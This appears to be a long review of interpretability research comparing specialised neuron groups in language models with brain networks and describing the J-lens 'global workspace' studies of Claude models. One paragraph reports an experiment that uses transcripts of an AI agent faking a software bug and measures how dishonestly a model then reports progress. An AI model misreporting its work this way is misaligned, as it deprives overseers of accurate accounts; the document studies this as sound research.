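The lists might simply reflect what the problems are about, since sums contain digits and social problems contain people. To test this, Han and colleagues applied the same method to GPT-2 small, which has learned many of the relevant words but cannot solve most of the problems. They counted how often it ranked the right answer higher for both problems in a pair, where guessing would score 25%. It did so for 77% of the language pairs but only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social reasoning pairs, because it tended to rank the same answer higher in both versions.

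GPT-2's lists separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not separate those three from each other. Without the language tasks, little difference remained between same-domain and cross-domain overlap. The tasks and the method are therefore not enough to produce the four groups by themselves. But GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, about 200 times fewer than the smallest of the other models, and it differs from them in more than its ability to reason. Large models also have much richer representations of what words mean, which could help separate the domains.

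As a further control, the team grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were in meaning, using four measures, and compared each grouping with the domains. A network trained to judge sentence similarity gave the best match, at 0.39, followed by vectors based on which words occur together (0.36), counts of shared words (0.12), and Qwen's own starting lists of numbers for each token (0.04). Neuron overlap scored 0.78, about twice the best of these.

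After the team adjusted for each of the four measures, neurons for tasks in the same domain still overlapped more than neurons for tasks in different domains. The difference was smallest after the adjustment for sentence similarity, which measures meaning better than the other three. None of the measures used the large models' own middle layers, which probably hold their richest representations of meaning. The measures also covered only the prompts, not the answers. The team calculated attribution just before the answer, so some neurons on the lists may help produce a type of answer, such as a number, rather than work out the answer itself.

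### How far these neurons are modules

Ablating a set of neurons harms performance on its own kind of task more than on the others, as expected of a module. This selectivity is strongest for language and formal reasoning. The study does not show that the neurons are most active during their own kind of task, because attribution depends on how a neuron's activity changes between two similar problems, not on its overall activity.

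The choice of tasks partly explains the overlap. The formal set includes four versions of addition and subtraction, with two or three numbers and in symbols or words, and these are similar enough that they should share many neurons. The large overlap between arithmetic and program-reading is more informative, since the two look quite different. Similarly, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples followed by a new case. But three of the social tasks also use worked examples this way, so the format alone cannot explain why physical and social tasks use separate sets of neurons.

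The names of the domains come from neuroscience, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. They assigned each task to the brain network they expected it to engage. The grouping algorithm offers some independent support, but the team set it to produce four groups, so it could not have shown that three or seven would fit better. Physical reasoning overlaps most with the other domains in the models, and it is also the least distinct of the four in the brain.

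The lists of neurons also leave out much of the model, because they contain no attention heads and cover only the last position before the answer. If the model works out who did what to whom at an earlier word, the lists may miss the neurons involved. Separate neurons do not imply separate concepts either, since two groups with no neurons in common could read the same direction in the residual stream. For example, one group might use the information that an object is heavy to predict that it will sink, and another might use it to work out why someone asked for help.

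The choice of a 0.1% cutoff strongly affects how separate the domains look. At 0.05%, the overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across them. The ratio fell to 2.1 at 1% and to 1.4 at 5%, where the overlaps were 14.1% and 10.2%. Longer lists overlap more for mathematical reasons, but the ablations also showed less separation at larger cutoffs. In Qwen2.5-32B, changing the top 5% of neurons lowered performance by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points in other domains. The most influential neurons are quite specialised, but specialisation decreases gradually down the list, and none of the groups has a clear boundary.

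Finally, the team kept only problems that a model solved in both versions, and only tasks in which it did so for at least 60% of the pairs. This left 35 tasks for OLMo and all 46 for the largest Qwen model. The rule is sensible, because a model that cannot add has no neurons for correct addition to find. But it leaves open whether models use the same neurons when they perform poorly, or when one problem calls for several kinds of reasoning.

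Problems that combine domains would also show whether the groups are encapsulated. Han and colleagues suggest that the language neurons in early layers interpret the sentence and reasoning neurons then work on the result, which would fit where they found the neurons. They did not test this and leave the exchange of information between systems to future work. They point out that this exchange should be easier to study in a language model than in a brain, because researchers can record every neuron and connection in the model.

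### Earlier searches for a language network

Neuroscientists find the language network in a person's brain with a localizer, a short experiment in which the person reads sentences and strings of invented words. The network consists of the areas that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the same experiment on language models with 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words. They treated each number in the residual stream after each layer as a unit, which gives 131,072 units in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They then picked the 1% of units that responded most selectively to sentences.

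Setting these units to zero destroyed the models' ability to use language. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral normally continued "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so after the team removed an equal number of random units. Without the selected units, it produced "fox" and "fool" run together over and over. In all ten models the team tested, removing language units lowered scores on tests of grammar and comprehension much more than removing random units did.

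The results for reasoning were mixed. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units like those of the multiple-demand network by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. They looked for theory-of-mind units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, which also involve false information but no mistaken person. Removing the multiple-demand units had the expected effect in three of ten models, and removing the theory-of-mind units did so in four. The team tested each ability on only one benchmark, in models with no more than 13 billion parameters, and used only ten stories of each type to find the theory-of-mind units.

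Han and colleagues found more consistent groups in larger models and with many more examples, but the two studies also looked for different things. The localizer finds units that respond when the model reads a sentence, while attribution patching finds neurons that determine a particular answer, such as "are" rather than "is". This may explain why the two sets of language units behave so differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without its language units cannot understand a question on any subject, but Han and colleagues' changes to language neurons hardly affected arithmetic. The neurons that determine a grammatical choice are probably only a small part of what a model needs in order to read.

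The localizer study also faces a technical objection. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that some units have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. These outliers can easily show large differences between two conditions, and even storing their values less precisely can ruin a model. Setting them to zero might therefore cause a collapse unrelated to language. Removing random units does not rule this out, because a random sample would contain few outliers. Han and colleagues avoided most of this problem by replacing activity with values the model produces on real problems.

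### Circuits that can do a task alone

Hanna and colleagues set a stricter standard for finding the parts of a model behind a task. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that can do the task almost alone. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they compared the circuits for five tasks about linguistic form, such as verb agreement, with those for five tasks that use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city. Following Mahowald and colleagues, they call these formal and functional tasks, so "formal" here refers to grammar and word forms, not mathematics.

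To test a circuit, they run the model on an original problem and replace the signals on every connection outside the circuit with signals from an altered problem. They then calculate its faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

Here m is the score of the intact model, m_0 is its score when everything comes from the altered problem, and m_C is its score when only the circuit works normally. If these are 0.9, −0.7 and 0.66, then F is 1.36 / 1.6 = 0.85, so the circuit recovers 85% of the performance, which was the minimum for a circuit in this study. Han and colleagues applied no such test, so their lists contain neurons that influence an answer but may be far from sufficient to produce it.

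The circuits showed little sign of a single language network. The median overlap was 0.15 between two tasks about form and 0.11 between a task about form and a functional task. Every circuit included all of the model's feed-forward networks. This is compatible with Han and colleagues' findings, because they report separation between neurons inside those networks. Their overlap across domains rose to about 10% when they used longer lists. The two studies counted different things, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but both suggest that separation is clearest among the parts of the model that most influence a task.

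Hanna and colleagues found more support for the division in a different test, where they ran the circuit for one task on another. Circuits for linguistic form recovered a median of 11% of performance on other form tasks, and functional circuits recovered a median of 14% on other functional tasks. Across the two groups, the medians were only 1% and 5%. An algorithm that grouped tasks by these results put all the form tasks together. But 11% is still low, so a circuit for one kind of grammar is a poor substitute for another. The results fit a family of related mechanisms better than a single language module.

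### Where social reasoning meets language

Pragmatics, understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words, could belong with either language or social reasoning. If someone says "It's cold in here" while looking at an open window, a listener has to work out what the speaker wants. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked in *On Emergent Social World Models* whether language models handle such cases with the same mechanisms they use for theory of mind.

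Across 48 models, accuracy on theory of mind tasks and accuracy on pragmatics tasks had a correlation of 0.68. Models that are better in general would do well on both, so the correlation alone is weak evidence about mechanisms. When the comparison accounted for each model's size and training, theory of mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than general language tests did.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also used localizers to search inside the models. To improve on the earlier study, which had ten stories per condition, they generated 100 new items for each condition, based on experiments that had already found the theory-of-mind network in people. The items covered false beliefs, economic games, moral intentions and communication. They report causal evidence that theory-of-mind units exist, but call the evidence that pragmatics uses the same mechanisms "suggestive".

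If that holds up, the boundary between language and social reasoning lies between linguistic form and the use of language, as Mahowald and colleagues' distinction would predict, rather than between tasks about wording and tasks about people. Han and colleagues' experiment could not have found this, because all eight of their language tasks concern the forms and meanings of words and none requires working out what a speaker intends.

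### Why a model might specialise

One explanation for specialised brain regions is that they save energy, because active neurons use a lot of it and a specialised brain needs only a few of them for each task. Nothing in a transformer's training penalises it for using many neurons at once. Han and colleagues therefore argue that the need to save energy cannot be necessary for specialisation, although it may still contribute in the brain.

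They propose that separate sets of neurons form mainly because they reduce interference. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to rule out suspects by logic, judge a character's motives and decide whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons represented all of this at once, the signals could get mixed up. Sharing neurons could also cause interference during learning, since adjusting a neuron to improve arithmetic could damage what the model has learned about people.

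Some support for this explanation comes from simpler networks. Han and colleagues cite an image network that learned to recognise both faces and objects and developed a separate part for each, but they did not test the explanation themselves. A model can also limit interference without separate neurons, by storing concepts in directions that are almost at right angles. To test the role of interference, researchers could train otherwise identical models on data that mix the domains to different degrees and see whether the neurons become more separate.

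Han and colleagues also compare their result to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species such as bats and birds both evolve wings. If brains and language models reach the same organisation independently, it may be a general feature of intelligent systems. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so they are not entirely independent of brains. People tend to write about mathematics, emotions and falling objects in different words and often in different documents, and a model could learn some of its divisions from those differences.

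### Models trained to have specialised parts

Some researchers deliberately train specialisation into a model. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which handles text, images and sound. They gave each unit a fixed place on a flat sheet, loosely modelled on the surface of the brain, and trained the model further to reduce a combined loss:

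total loss = task loss + α × spatial loss

The task loss keeps the model's answers close to those of the original model. The spatial loss penalises the model when nearby units respond differently, and the constant α sets the weight of this penalty. The training used about 4,500 videos, without any brain data or labels for kinds of task.

The resulting model, Topo-Omni, has clusters of units that respond to sentences, to demanding arithmetic and to stories about false beliefs. The last of these, the theory-of-mind cluster, is the weakest, scoring 0.15 on a measure of how clearly units distinguish two conditions, compared with 0.54 for arithmetic and 1.39 for language. Specialisation did not measurably reduce performance on a test that combines images, sound and text, where Topo-Omni scored 43.8% and the original model 43.4%.

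The evidence for separate clusters is stronger for images than for language and reasoning. When AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the units most selective for faces, the model lost almost all ability to identify faces but could still recognise bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for those other categories left face recognition almost intact. The language and reasoning clusters have had no comparable test, so the only evidence for them is that their units respond selectively.

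*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026) describes a model with the division built into its structure. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only some of several parallel sub-networks called experts. Developers usually use this design to save computation, but Han and colleagues trained the experts to specialise in ways modelled on brain networks. They report that this preserved the model's reasoning performance and made the model easier to interpret and steer.

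Both models are evidence that a network can have brain-like divisions and still perform well. They are weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such divisions, because their designers built some of the division in. If developers train an expert for social reasoning, later finding that it handles social reasoning shows only that the training worked. Topo-Omni's designers specified less, training neighbouring units to respond alike without choosing what each cluster should do. They also trained a copy without the spatial loss, and its selective units for images matched human brain responses about as well. This suggests that much of the selectivity for images develops without the spatial loss, which mainly gathers similar units together.

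## The concepts a model can report and reason with

Han and colleagues found largely separate sets of neurons for different kinds of reasoning, but they did not test how those neurons exchange information. The neurons may do so by reading the same directions in the residual stream. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe directions in Anthropic's Claude models that could let neurons exchange information this way. Because people can usually put into words the thoughts they reason with, the team looked for directions that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, then tested whether the model also reasons with them.

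The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds one direction per layer for every token in the vocabulary. Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some also cover the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

### From an activation to a list of words

Suppose a researcher slightly increases one number in the residual stream at a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters many numbers at the last layer, at the same text position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each number at the last layer changes with each number at the middle layer.

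The entries differ from text to text, because later layers respond differently in different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues computed the table for 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, similar to the text that models learn from, and took the average:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all texts and all positions with t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Including later positions lets the lens find concepts that affect what the model writes later, even if they have no effect on the next word.

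To read an activation h, the team multiplies it by this average table and then scores the result against the vocabulary, as the model itself does after its last layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) h))

In this formula, norm rescales the list, W holds the weights for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, on average across contexts.

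In a toy example, the residual stream has only two numbers, and the activation at a middle layer is (1, 3). On average, the later layers double the second number and move it to first place, and move the first number to second place. The lens therefore turns (1, 3) into (6, 1). If the first number of the result is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "the", "spider" scores 6 and "the" scores 1. The J-lens direction for "spider" at this layer is (0, 2), because the score for "spider" is twice the activation's second number.

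### Why the average matters

The Jacobian for a single text reflects both what a direction generally makes the model more likely to say and how that text uses the direction. For example, a direction that stands for "spider" might raise the score of "8" by 0.9 in a question about legs and by 0 in two other texts, while raising the score of "spider" by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The question alone would suggest that the direction means "8". Averaging over the three texts gives 0.3 for "8" and 0.5 for "spider", which is the better label.

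Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out that this average favours directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer, stay roughly constant across token positions and have consistent effects in different contexts. They could use this to explain earlier results with the lens without assuming that the model has a workspace. The J-lens did better than two older methods when averaged over only ten texts, and using 1,000 brought modest further gains.

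The logit lens, the simpler of those older methods, scores a middle-layer activation directly against the vocabulary, as if the later layers made no difference. In the two-number example, it would score "spider" 1 and "the" 3. The logit lens and the J-lens agree in the last few layers, where little processing remains, but differ in earlier ones. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares them on Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

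The other method, the tuned lens, trains a separate conversion for each layer to predict the model's final output. It tends to skip the intermediate steps. On a question that required the model to identify Mars to reach the answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from early on, while the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn.

Gurnee and colleagues compared all three on six sets of prompts for which they knew the unspoken intermediate word. The J-lens found it most reliably on every set, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two. An outside comparison in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) also found a small difference. In the later middle layers of the open model Minerva-7B, the J-lens found 25 answers that the model represented but did not give, compared with 21 for the logit lens.

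### What belongs to the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues defined the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, with positive coefficients. They had noticed that only a few J-lens directions are strongly active at once. A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so without a limit on the number of directions, researchers could write almost any activation as a sum of them in many different ways and would learn little from it.

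To find how much of an activation lies in the J-space, an algorithm looks for the few directions whose combination comes closest to the activation. For example, the activation might be (3, 1), with "spider" as the direction (1, 0) and "web" as the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the algorithm can use only one direction, three times "spider" leaves a remainder of (0, 1), which has length 1. The best multiple of "web" leaves a remainder of length 1.8, so the algorithm picks "spider". The J-space part of the activation is (3, 0), and the remainder (0, 1) lies outside the J-space.

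In this example, the J-space part accounts for 90% of the squared length, but in Claude it never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations. Most of what the model represents lies outside it. The directions that make up the J-space also change from one position to the next, unlike the two-dimensional channels that Wang deleted, which are fixed regions of the residual stream.

### From a spider to an ant

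To test whether the model uses these concepts, the team swaps two of them. They work out how much of each concept an activation contains, exchange the two amounts and leave everything else alone. If c₁ is the amount of "spider" along its direction v₁, and c₂ is the amount of "ant" along v₂, the new activation is

h′ = h + (c₂ − c₁) v₁ + (c₁ − c₂) v₂

Suppose the stream has three numbers, where the first stands for "spider" and the second for "ant". Swapping the two concepts turns (5, 1, 7) into (1, 5, 7). In a real model, the directions for two concepts overlap, so the team must calculate the two amounts together to avoid counting the shared part twice.

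To continue the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. When Sonnet 4.5 was given this text, "spider" appeared in the J-lens readout at middle layers, although the word was in neither the text nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" at every position changed the most likely answer from 8 to 6.

The "spider" direction might contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. If so, swapping "spider" for "ant" and swapping "8" for "6" should work at the same layers. But across many such questions, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swaps of the answer, so the model was still using the concept to work out the answer.

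Gurnee and colleagues tested the method on 50 questions that each require one unstated intermediate step, replacing the concept in that step with a random one of the same kind. The model's most likely answer changed to fit the new concept in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions worked much less often.

A sum with several steps allows a more exact test. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the correct answer is 49, and the intermediate results are 21 and 42. The team put 63 in place of each in turn:

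| Swap in Sonnet 4.5 | Remaining calculation | New top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

The same number led to different answers depending on which step it replaced, so the swap did more than push the model towards saying 63. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect. The model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space and then use the result within it.

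The J-space can also hold a plan. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 ended the next line with "coming fight", and "fight" was in the readout before that line began. When the team replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light", so the swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

### One country, many questions

If different parts of the model read the same concept, one swap should change the answers to many questions. The team gave the model sentences about France and made the same swap inside the model each time, replacing "France" with "China". The capital changed from Paris to Beijing, the language from French to Chinese and the continent from Europe to Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, adds that the currency became the yuan, and argues that the swap would have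 changed one answer at most if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. But the swap covered every position and a range of layers, so it may have changed several copies. The result is better evidence that these questions use the same format for the country than that they all read it from one place.

The full test had 192 trials, divided equally among countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions, and for each question the team tried all 12 ways of replacing one of four items with another. The expected answer ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when the team subtracted the old concept and added the new one at double strength.

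At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, and number-word swaps never succeeded. The other 34 successes were mostly month swaps, and the rest were animal swaps. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens direction, and number words were the weakest. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them along directions that don't match their words. The sum in the previous test fits this pattern, since the model used the J-space for the results it had calculated but not for the 4 and 17 it had read.

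*MicroLens* (2026), an outside study, found a similar limit. J-lens swaps worked in the middle layers for facts about countries, but succeeded at most 7% of the time when the task was to translate a word or give its opposite. Copying in the new word's whole activation worked in 80% to 88% of cases, so the information was at that position but not along the J-lens direction. The evidence that a model uses one concept to answer many questions is therefore strong for countries but patchy elsewhere.

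### Is the J-space part of a concept special?

The team also tested whether the model reports what is in the J-space. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the readout before the model answered, and swapping it for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". In another test, they told the model that they might have inserted a thought into its activations, and added the J-lens direction for a word such as "lightning" while it read the question. The model did not say "lightning" elsewhere in its response. Across 100 words, it named the added word in most trials.

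Instructions can also bring concepts into the J-space. When the team told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the readout. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" at later layers. Telling the model that a concept was irrelevant reduced how often it appeared, but not to zero.

The lens picks out directions by their effect on output, so changing them should change what the model reports. But other directions that carry the same concept might work just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each concept without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held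 only about 6% to 7% of the variance.

They repeated the experiment in which the model thinks of an item, swapping one part at a time. Using the J-space parts moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders. This is a looser standard than making the model actually name the item. A similar test on 90 questions with an unspoken step required the new answer to come first:

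| Part swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Unspoken step: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the words | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, the team swapped the remainder but kept the relevant J-space amounts at their normal values. The small effect on naming disappeared, and most of the effect on reasoning did too. Later layers had apparently been using the remainder to rebuild the concept inside the J-space.

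The team rescaled both parts to the same size before swapping them, although the J-space part is originally only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The naming result therefore shows how effective the two parts are at equal strength, not that 6% or 7% of a concept normally has nearly all the effect on naming. For reasoning, swapping the remainder still changed more than a quarter of the answers until the team blocked its route through the J-space.

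A training experiment gives separate evidence that what a model is disposed to say affects how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 only on what it should write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. They then gave it 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had faked a software bug, and asked for a progress report without asking it to reflect. The training lowered the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 is an open admission and 1 is presenting the bug as real. Removing the J-lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22, but left the original model's score at 0.25. On a second set of tests, the same kind of removal reversed only part of the improvement.

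### What the model can do without it

A model can know something and use it without relying on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 short passages in an unnamed language and asked for different things that all depend on knowing the language. In a second experiment, they used passages with lines of a roughly constant length. The model could continue the text with line breaks in the right places, state how long a line was, or give the first letter of that number. The table shows one passage from each experiment:

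| Task | Normal response | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish passage, "Spanish" → "French"** | | |
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether it changes language partway | Yes | Yes |
| **Line length, numbers in the forties → sixties** | | |
| State the length | 46 | 65 |
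| Give the number's first letter | F | S |
| Continue with line breaks | Break near the usual column | Same place |

The pattern held across eight passages in the first experiment and eleven in the second. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all the language tasks, including those the swap did not affect. This is a clear example of the gap Tiwari and colleagues measured between what researchers can read from a model and what the model uses.

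The team made the language swap only at the positions of the question, so the model could still have relied on the unchanged passage to continue in Spanish. The line-length experiment avoids this weakness because its swap covered every position. In its readout, number words were absent when the model only had to break the lines, and appeared when it had to report or use the length. The model tracked the length in both cases, but the task determined whether that information entered the J-space.

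The team calls tasks that do not need the J-space "automatic" and those that do "flexible". To test the division more widely, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers. They spared directions for the model's ten most likely next words to avoid simply blocking the answer. Removal across the most layers reduced accuracy on questions with an unspoken step almost to zero. At most positions in ordinary text, removal changed the model's predictions much less.

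They then tested 14 kinds of task. Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all of its performance on multiple-choice questions, finding answers in a passage, and judging sentiment or grammar. Its scores fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries, sonnets, analogies and trivia questions. Its mathematics scores fell less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it could store intermediate results in the text.

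The trivia result does not fully fit the idea that simple recall is automatic. Many multiple-choice questions also need knowledge or thought, yet the model still answered them well. Most of the tasks it still did well require choosing a label or finding something already in the text, while most of those it did worse on require producing new content. The removal experiment does not show whether this difference or the one between automatic and flexible processing explains the results.

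Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" could simply mean "able to proceed without the J-space", but that would make it true by definition that automatic tasks do not need the J-space. They acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks will need it. *J-Space* also notes that removing more directions or working at later layers can make the model's writing incoherent, so the damage is not always selective.

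A smaller experiment avoids some of these problems by changing only the question. The team wrote descriptions that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one, and kept the 63 descriptions for which it reliably did both. Removing the J-lens direction for "France" at the earlier of the layers where the J-space is active hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when it had to name a different country, it failed about five times as often. The model could therefore name France without the concept in the J-space, but needed it there to avoid naming France.

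### What the lens can miss

The lens only has directions for single tokens. When a model represents blackmail, the readout may show just "black", and for photosynthesis it may show "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a related method, the template lens. For each word, they average the activations from passages that end just before the word would appear, then adjust the average to emphasize what distinguishes it from the averages for other words. Using this method to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer rather than the steps before it. Neither method shows how concepts are related. For example, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not reveal whether the model has linked the eight legs to the spider.

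The lens is also a linear approximation, so like attribution patching, it assumes that an effect grows in proportion to the change. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives an idea of how well this works. In 18 of 19 open models, adding a word's J-lens direction about halfway through the model made that word the most likely of 1,500 candidates at least 92% of the time. The lens predicted the effects on the other words less exactly, with an average correlation of 0.70 between predicted and measured effects.

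The lens can only find concepts through their effect on output, so it would miss a concept that the model reasons with but is not disposed to put into words. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. These layers may hold no concepts that the model could report, or they may hold them in a form the lens cannot read.

This dependence on words also limits what the lens can show about images. In one of the team's readouts, Sonnet 4.5 recognises what they call an image of a face. Their appendix describes it as an ASCII face, a drawing made of keyboard characters. The J-lens picked up the recognition at middle layers, where the logit lens gave mostly noise. But the model received the drawing as text, and the team reports no swap to test whether it used the concept. The example shows that a model can recognise a picture made of characters, but it doesn't show that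 photographs enter the J-space in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the J-space consists of words because Claude can only produce words. If they are right, a model that also generates images could develop a visual part of its workspace.

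## How shared concepts spread through the model, and how far the brain comparison holds

Replacing "France" with "China" inside Claude changed the capital, the language and the continent in its answers. For one change to have all these effects, many parts of the model must respond to the concept, and something must carry it to them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also measured which layers the J-space occupies, how much it holds at once and how strongly the rest of the model responds to it. Global workspace theory makes predictions about all three. But in that theory, a workspace connects encapsulated modules, and the team states that it has not shown that Claude's other processing consists of such modules.

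Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond and published three essays together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is the essay by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache. Another is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. The third is by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the study of "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT. All the commentators saw the research before publication, and Anthropic ran some of the experiments below after questions from Dehaene and Naccache.

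### A band of middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues number a model's layers from 0 to 100, so layer 50 is halfway through. To find where the J-space changes, they compared its directions at every pair of layers. Two layers count as similar if the same words lie close together in both. For example, "dog" might lie near "cat" and far from "tax" at both layer 50 and layer 60. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle and a short end.

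Other measurements put the middle block at about layers 38 to 92. The scores that the J-lens gives to words look nearly random before this block, while within it a few words stand out at each position. After the block, the readout mostly shows what the model is about to write. In the test where Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence while thinking about citrus fruit, the model was partway through the word "crookedly" when "orange" led the readout over a range of layers. In the last few layers, "edly", the next piece of the word, replaced it.

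Concepts also persist across neighbouring positions in the middle band. The team measured how often the top word at one position was still the top word a few positions later, and compared this with positions in shuffled order. The two rates barely differed in the early layers. Persistence rose sharply near layer 38 and fell again at the end, where the model predicts a separate next word for each position.

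A model can still use a concept that is no longer active, because attention can retrieve what earlier layers computed at any previous position. Gurnee and colleagues point out that human working memory has no such store and loses much of its content within seconds. A concept's persistence in the J-space may therefore reflect its relevance to the current passage more than the model's ability to remember it.

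The layer numbers given for these boundaries are also approximate. The team sampled only 25 layers, which makes the changes look more abrupt than they are, and in some models the change is gradual. Since these measurements all rely on the J-lens, the apparent start at layer 38 could just be the point where the lens begins to work.

### How much it holds at once

To count the active concepts, the team rebuilt each activation by adding J-lens directions one at a time. Any extra direction, even a random one, improves the fit a little, so they stopped counting when another J-lens direction helped no more than a random one would. The typical count was near zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 in the middle band. At those layers, the J-lens directions explained at most 10% more of the variance than an equal number of random directions.

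To find out what lies outside the J-space, the team compared it with directions from a sparse autoencoder. Only a small fraction of the directions lined up with the J-space. Most of the others represented syntax and other low-level information, which fits the finding that Claude can track the length of a line without putting it in the J-space.

Twenty-five directions are not 25 separate ideas. After Sonnet 4.5 had read the word "shark", its readout also contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". Butlin and colleagues add that "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" can each have their own token, so one idea may be counted several times. The count can also miss ideas, since "sheepdog", for example, may have no token of its own.

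The team therefore tested capacity with lists of 80 words separated by commas. At each comma, they counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 in the readout at any layer of the middle band. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words so far were present at a time, and one or two at any single layer. The number stayed flat as the list grew because older words dropped out.

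With lists from a single category, by contrast, nearly all 80 words were present within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model apparently represented the category "animals" through many animal words at once, rather than remembering each item. When a list switched from animals to colours, the first colour displaced most of the animal words.

Dehaene and Naccache first thought a capacity of 25 was too high to resemble the human workspace, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. They consider the later list results closer to a small number of coherent ideas. The comparison is loose because the six words are those in the readout, while the human figure is for items that people can hold and use. Claude could still use attention to retrieve a word that had left the readout.

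Competition between tasks would be stronger evidence of a bottleneck. When told to think about two concepts at once, the model could represent both at the same position. It had more difficulty doing multi-step arithmetic while representing another concept. Dehaene and Naccache describe the loss of performance as moderate and say it is unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace.

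### Amplification from layer to layer

Anything that a layer adds to the residual stream is available to later layers at the same position, but they may not respond to it. To measure how strongly they respond, the team passed one direction at a time through the next feed-forward network and compared the size of the output with that for random directions:

gain(v) = length of the output for v / median length of the output for random directions

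If random directions typically produce an output of length 0.2 and the "spider" direction produces one of length 2, the "spider" direction has a gain of 10. J-lens directions had a gain of about 1 before the middle band, which rose to roughly 10 within the band and fell again near the end. For comparison, the team measured the gain of the patterns that individual neurons add to the stream. It stayed close to 1 throughout, so the next layer responded to a typical neuron's output about as strongly as to a random direction.

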